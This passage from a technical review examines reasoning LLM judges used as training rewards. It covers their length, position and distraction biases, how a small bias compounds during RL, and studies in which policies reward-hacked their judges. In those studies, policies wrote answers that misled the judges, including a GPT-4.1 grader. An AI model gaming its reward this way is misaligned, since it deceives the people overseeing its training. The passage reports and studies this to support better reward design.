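In at least one published case, irrelevant material apparently misled two of the reasoning judges. Xu and colleagues took the case from RewardBench's hard chat questions. The question is whether a thumb war is violent, physically or psychologically, but the prompt opens with a description of armed conflict and the suffering it causes. One answer discusses armed conflict and never mentions thumb wars. The other, which is labeled as better, calls a thumb war a harmless, friendly competition.

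JudgeLRM chose the answer about armed conflict, calling it accurate and the other one inaccurate. RRM-7B wrote that the first answer didn't address the question directly. It then suggested that the question might be about war in general and wrote that it was confused. Xu and colleagues say that both judges preferred the wrong answer, but the output they print for RRM-7B contains no verdict. Their own judge, Rubric-ARM, first wrote a rule that the answer must say whether a thumb war is violent, and then chose correctly.

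The case shows that this kind of failure can happen but doesn't show how often. Xu and colleagues chose it to illustrate an advantage of their own model. They don't show the verdicts with the opening description removed, so JudgeLRM might have chosen the same answer without it. JudgeLRM does have trouble with this part of RewardBench more generally. Xu and colleagues measured its accuracy there at 56.1%, compared with 92.1% on ordinary chat questions. RRM-7B scored 69.5% on the hard questions, and the two 7B RM-R1 models scored 70.0% and 67.3%, but these scores combine errors caused by distraction with errors from other causes.

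## What happens when these judges supply the training reward

Researchers running an injection test choose a cue and add it once, but during reinforcement learning the language model being trained, called the policy, writes the answers and learns to produce more of whatever the judge overrates. A bias that lowers a judge's benchmark score by a point or two can therefore change how the policy answers every prompt.

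### How a small bias grows

Suppose a judge ignores length on 95% of prompts and picks the better answer on 80% of those. On the other 5% it always picks the longer answer, which is better half the time. Its overall accuracy is 78.5% instead of 80%, a difference smaller than the standard error on JudgeBench's 350 pairs.

Now let a policy train against this judge, starting with padding in 10% of its answers. Treat padding as one habit that the policy applies equally to all prompts. Padding earns a bonus *b* on 5% of prompts and changes nothing on the rest, so it earns 0.05*b* on average. In a simplified model of training, after *t* updates of size η,

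$$\text{odds}_t = \text{odds}_0 \, e^{0.05\, b\, \eta\, t}$$

where the odds are the padded answers divided by the unpadded ones. If 0.05*b*η is 0.01, the share of padded answers rises from 10% to 45% after 200 updates, 86% after 400 and over 99% after 1,000. A bias a tenth as strong would take ten times as long to have the same effect.

The growth stops if the judge penalises padding on the other 95% of prompts by at least *b*/19, because padding then earns no bonus on average. The policy might also learn to recognise the 5% of prompts and pad only there. The benchmark score doesn't show which will happen.

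A policy also keeps producing new answers during training, unlike a benchmark, whose answers are fixed. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* points out that the policy's outputs move steadily away from the text the reward model was trained on, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Training can therefore expose errors that no benchmark pair would reveal.

Position bias is harder for a policy to exploit than length bias, because the policy can't choose the slot in which the judge reads its answer. Position bias mainly harms training by weakening the reward signal. If a judge always picks the first slot and the policy's answer is always in it, every answer in a GRPO group gets the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them.

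### Policies trained with RM-R1 and Rubric-ARM

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using either RM-R1 or their own Rubric-ARM as the reward. The table shows the results, with the four IFEval scores averaged.

| Test | Graded by | Untrained | With RM-R1 | With Rubric-ARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Program | 77.3 | 78.4 | 81.0 |
| IFBench | Program | 28.2 | 30.6 | 34.8 |
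| AlpacaEval, raw | Language model | 33.5 | 53.2 | 56.2 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Language model | 36.2 | 42.7 | 44.8 |
| Average | | 46.8 | 52.3 | 55.4 |

IFEval and IFBench test whether answers follow precise instructions. In AlpacaEval, a language model compares each answer with one from a reference model, and the length-controlled version estimates what the win rate would be if the two answers were equally long. The overall average counts the two AlpacaEval scores as one.

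Nearly four-fifths of the average gain with RM-R1 comes from AlpacaEval, where the raw score rose by 19.7 points but the length-controlled score rose by only 6.5. The raw score was lower than the length-controlled score before training and 10.5 points higher afterwards, which suggests that the answers grew longer. Rubric-ARM's results show the same pattern, with a difference of 11.4 points. Both policies' length-controlled scores still improved, so padding doesn't explain the whole gain.

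A raw score can also rise while the length-controlled score falls. Xu and colleagues list results for OnlineRubrics, another group's method that writes new grading criteria as the policy trains. It raised the same model's raw AlpacaEval score to 55.0 but lowered its length-controlled score from 36.2 to 30.4.

The GRPO experiment doesn't compare against a scalar model, but Xu and colleagues' DPO results include one. In their DPO setup, a judge labels pairs of answers and the policy learns from the labels. The comparison is rough because the Skywork scores come from earlier papers.

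| Judge that labelled the pairs | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard, raw | Arena-Hard, style-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 33.5 | 36.2 | 51.3 | 42.8 |
| Skywork (scalar) | 44.8 | 41.5 | 55.1 | 50.3 |
| Rubric-RM (imitation only) | 47.0 | 41.3 | 52.9 | 53.1 |
| Rubric-ARM (reinforcement learning) | 47.1 | 42.5 | 57.8 | 59.5 |

Arena-Hard is another test that a language model grades, and its style control corrects for length and formatting. This control widens Rubric-ARM's lead over Skywork from 2.7 points to 9.2, while correcting for length on AlpacaEval narrows the lead from 2.3 points to 1.0. The two tests give conflicting evidence on whether the reasoning judge's advantage depends on style. Rubric-RM also overtakes Skywork on Arena-Hard once style is controlled, so rubrics without reinforcement learning may explain part of the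 improvement there.

### Conflicting results for the Reward Reasoning Model

*Reward Reasoning Model* describes using a 32B judge to train a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The 7B model wrote eight answers to each question, and the judge compared each one with four others chosen at random. The Elo system, used for chess ratings, converted the wins and losses into rewards. Accuracy improved steadily on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. These questions have known answers, so a model can't raise its score just by writing answers the judge prefers.

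In a separate experiment, different judges labeled 80,000 pairs, and Qwen2.5-7B was trained on the labels with DPO. Its Arena-Hard score rose from 18.3 to 55.4 with labels from the 32B judge and to 51.9 with labels from GPT-4o, but the confidence intervals for those two results overlap. DPO is also a less demanding test than GRPO, because the pairs are fixed before training, so training can't reward the policy for new answers that the judge overrates.

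In an outside test, *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the same 32B judge to train Qwen3-8B on prompts from Chatbot Arena. The policy received a reward of 1 if the judge preferred its answer to a reference answer and −1 otherwise. The reward rose throughout training, but the policy's average score on tests of mathematics, science, code, instruction following and conversation collapsed. With an ordinary Qwen3-14B as the judge, the average kept improving.

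The prompts may explain why the two groups' results differ. The developers trained on questions where the judge could often work out the answer, whereas Chatbot Arena prompts include many open-ended requests. Padding alone probably didn't cause the collapse, because Lai and colleagues gave a reward of −1 to any answer more than 60% longer than a short reference or 40% longer than a long one.

Lai and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning on correct verdicts makes a judge more useful as a reward. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B as judges, then used the original and trained versions of each to supply the reward for a Qwen3-8B policy.

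| Judge | Policy's average with the untrained judge | After training on verdicts | After training on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.1 | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 59.1 | 59.4 | 61.7 |

The policy scored 53.9 before any of this training. Training the 8B judge on verdicts alone raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2% but made almost no difference to the policy's score. R-Align, the group's own method, rewards a judgement only if the verdict is right and the reasons are sound, and it added about two points.

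For the 8B judge, the average obscures opposite results on two kinds of test. The policy trained on the verdict-trained judge's rewards did worse than the one trained on the untrained judge's rewards on all five tests with checkable answers, but better on all three that a language model grades. For example, it scored 6.5 points lower on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition and 6.5 higher on Arena-Hard. We'd expect this from a policy that had learned to get high scores from judges, but the pattern is much less clear with the 14B judge.

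### Reasoning and non-reasoning judges compared

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated gpt-oss-120b, a large open reasoning model, as the "gold-standard" judge and had it score answers from 0 to 9. They then trained Qwen3 models to predict those scores, either immediately or after reasoning. They trained the main reasoning judges first to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and then with GRPO.

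Each judge supplied the reward for policies built on small Llama and Qwen models. A run lasted up to 1,200 updates, during which the judge scored more than a million answers. At intervals, gpt-oss-120b graded the policy's answers to 1,000 prompts held out from training.

Almost every policy eventually got close to full marks from the judge it trained with. But with the non-reasoning judges, the grades from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell steeply. This is reward hacking, where a policy earns more reward while its answers get worse. Larger judges only delayed the fall, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it either. With the main 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the grades from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, most quickly after 700 to 1,000 updates.

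The table compares five of the judges. Agreement with gpt-oss-120b is Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policy's grades from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rise, then fall |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Rise, then fall |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Rise, then fall |
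| 4B, reasoning, imitation then reinforcement learning | 85.9 | Keep rising |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation then reinforcement learning | 89.3 | Keep rising |

When the researchers read the highly graded answers, they found that the policies had learned to mislead the judges instead of writing better answers. One of these policies, built on Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.6% on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts with GPT-4.1 as the grader, slightly above DeepSeek-R1's 89.2%. Switching to a different grader therefore didn't prevent the deception, though OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b.

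The result for reinforcement learning alone matters most for J1 and JudgeLRM, which also skip the imitation stage. In this study, a judge trained to reason by reinforcement learning alone was no safer as a reward than one that didn't reason. The judges that imitated gpt-oss-120b may have succeeded because they judge better, or because they copied its blind spots along with its reasoning. In the second case, a policy that exploits those blind spots in training would also get high grades from gpt-oss-120b. Grades from people would help separate the two explanations.

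Liu, Yu and colleagues also trained 8B judges to imitate reasoning that averaged 43, 200 or 982 tokens. Policies trained with the judge that reasoned least showed the worst reward hacking, and those trained with the judge that reasoned most got the best grades on average. The grader was again gpt-oss-120b, so the same doubt applies.

### Controlling length and position during training

Developers who use generative reward models still guard against length bias. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a technical report on a large reasoning model, describes varied training data and adversarial examples as first steps against it. The main defence is to monitor the policy during training. If its answers grow longer without gains in task success or depth of reasoning, the developers recalibrate the reward model.

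NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes using GRPO to train a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a reasoning judge, then using that judge to train a smaller chat model. The chat model's output quickly got longer, but mostly in its private reasoning, which the judge never saw. NVIDIA therefore doesn't regard the growth as reward hacking. Longer reasoning may have produced better answers.

To control the growth, NVIDIA compares the lengths of the answers to the same prompt. An answer of length $\ell$ gets the weight

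$$w = 1 - \frac{\ell - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

The training program subtracts the group's average weight from each answer's weight, halves the result and adds it to that answer's reward. For answers of 200, 300 and 600 tokens, the adjustments are about +0.21, +0.08 and −0.29. The longest answer still earns a higher reward than the shortest if the judge rates it more than half a point higher, on a scale of roughly 1 to 5. NVIDIA makes the same adjustment for the private reasoning, and adds a bonus for the shortest answer if it is also among the best. Verbosity fell by 30% with no loss of accuracy.

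In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), training Qwen3-8B with standard GRPO and human-preference rewards doubled the average length of its answers on an Arena-Hard test, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With the paper's method, which rescales rewards according to length, the average stayed nearly the same, at 1,178 tokens, while the test score rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

Length controls improve policies but also hide the judge's own length bias. If the training program penalises long answers, a policy may stay concise even though the judge would have rewarded padding. The runs by NVIDIA and by Lai and colleagues used length controls, so they can't show whether their reasoning judges favour long answers.

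NVIDIA handles position bias by arranging the 16 answers to a prompt in a circle and having the judge compare each one with the next. Every answer therefore appears once in the first slot and once in the second. If the first slot always adds the same bonus, every answer gets it once, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group average.

None of these studies tracks a reasoning judge's length, position and distraction biases during a policy's training. Researchers could save the policy every 200 updates, add padding or an irrelevant sentence to some of its answers, and check how often the judge's preference changes. Running this test without a length penalty on a scalar model and a reasoning judge that share the same base and training data would show whether reasoning slows the growth of a bias.

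### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts a better policy

The 32B Reward Reasoning Model and Qwen3-14B differed by less than a point on each of the three benchmarks that Lai and colleagues used, yet the policy trained with one judge collapsed and the policy trained with the other improved. Across the judges they used to train policies, the correlation between a judge's accuracy and its policy's average score was only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark.

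A stricter score, which counts a verdict only if its reasons match a reference explanation, had correlations of 0.92 to 0.96. On HelpSteer3, 59% of the Reward Reasoning Model's correct verdicts failed this check, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. The stricter score looks promising, but it comes from the group that proposes training on it. Also, with so few judges, a single collapsed policy can greatly change the correlation.

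Larger studies also find that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it trains a policy, though these findings are not specific to reasoning judges. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to each test question. Benchmark scores correlated with the quality of the chosen answers at 0.87. They then trained policies by reinforcement learning with 17 scalar reward models. Very weak reward models produced weak policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies of similar quality.

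Picking from 16 existing answers puts much less pressure on a reward model than training does, because the policy doesn't change in response. Malik and colleagues found another reason for the difference, which is that some reward models with top benchmark scores trained poor policies when the policy came from a different base model. The researchers advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of using the finished reward model.

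A reward model's benchmark accuracy also predicts training results better when the benchmark matches the task. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train policies with GRPO. Accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while accuracy on a cultural awareness benchmark explained more than 60%.

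Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are. According to Malik and colleagues, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that the spread of scores across a policy's answers to one prompt also affects training. If a judge gives most answers a 7, the policy has little to learn from, even if the judge's few distinctions are right. This is a risk for pointwise judges such as J1, which often produce ties. Liu, Yu and colleagues reduced it by averaging the scores from 0 to 9, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, so two answers with the same most likely score could still earn different rewards.

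### What reasoning costs

The next table gives Xu and colleagues' timings for more judges, including their own measurements of the two rubric judges. The last column shows how long 2,048 judgements would take at the same rate. One update in NVIDIA's set-up needs that many, with 128 prompts, 16 answers per prompt and one comparison per answer.

| Judge | Seconds per 100 prompts | Minutes per 2,048 judgements |
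|---|---|---|
| JudgeLRM-7B | 26 | 9 |
| Rubric-ARM (two 8B models) | 34 | 11 |
| Rubric-RM-8B | 105 | 36 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-7B | 171 | 58 |
| Reward Reasoning Model, 7B | 203 | 69 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-7B | 260 | 89 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-14B | 382 | 130 |

Developers would spread this work over many chips, so the judges' relative times matter more than the absolute ones. Rubric-ARM takes about an eighth as long as RM-R1-Qwen-7B, so a judge can supply a useful reward without writing at length.

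Liu, Yu and colleagues used 32 A100 chips to train each policy and another 32 to run the reasoning judge. A full run took about 120 hours, so the judge used roughly 3,800 chip-hours. Training took about six times as long when the judge compared every pair of answers to a prompt instead of scoring one answer at a time. Comparing every pair among NVIDIA's 16 answers would take 120 judgements per prompt, while comparing them in a circle takes only 16.
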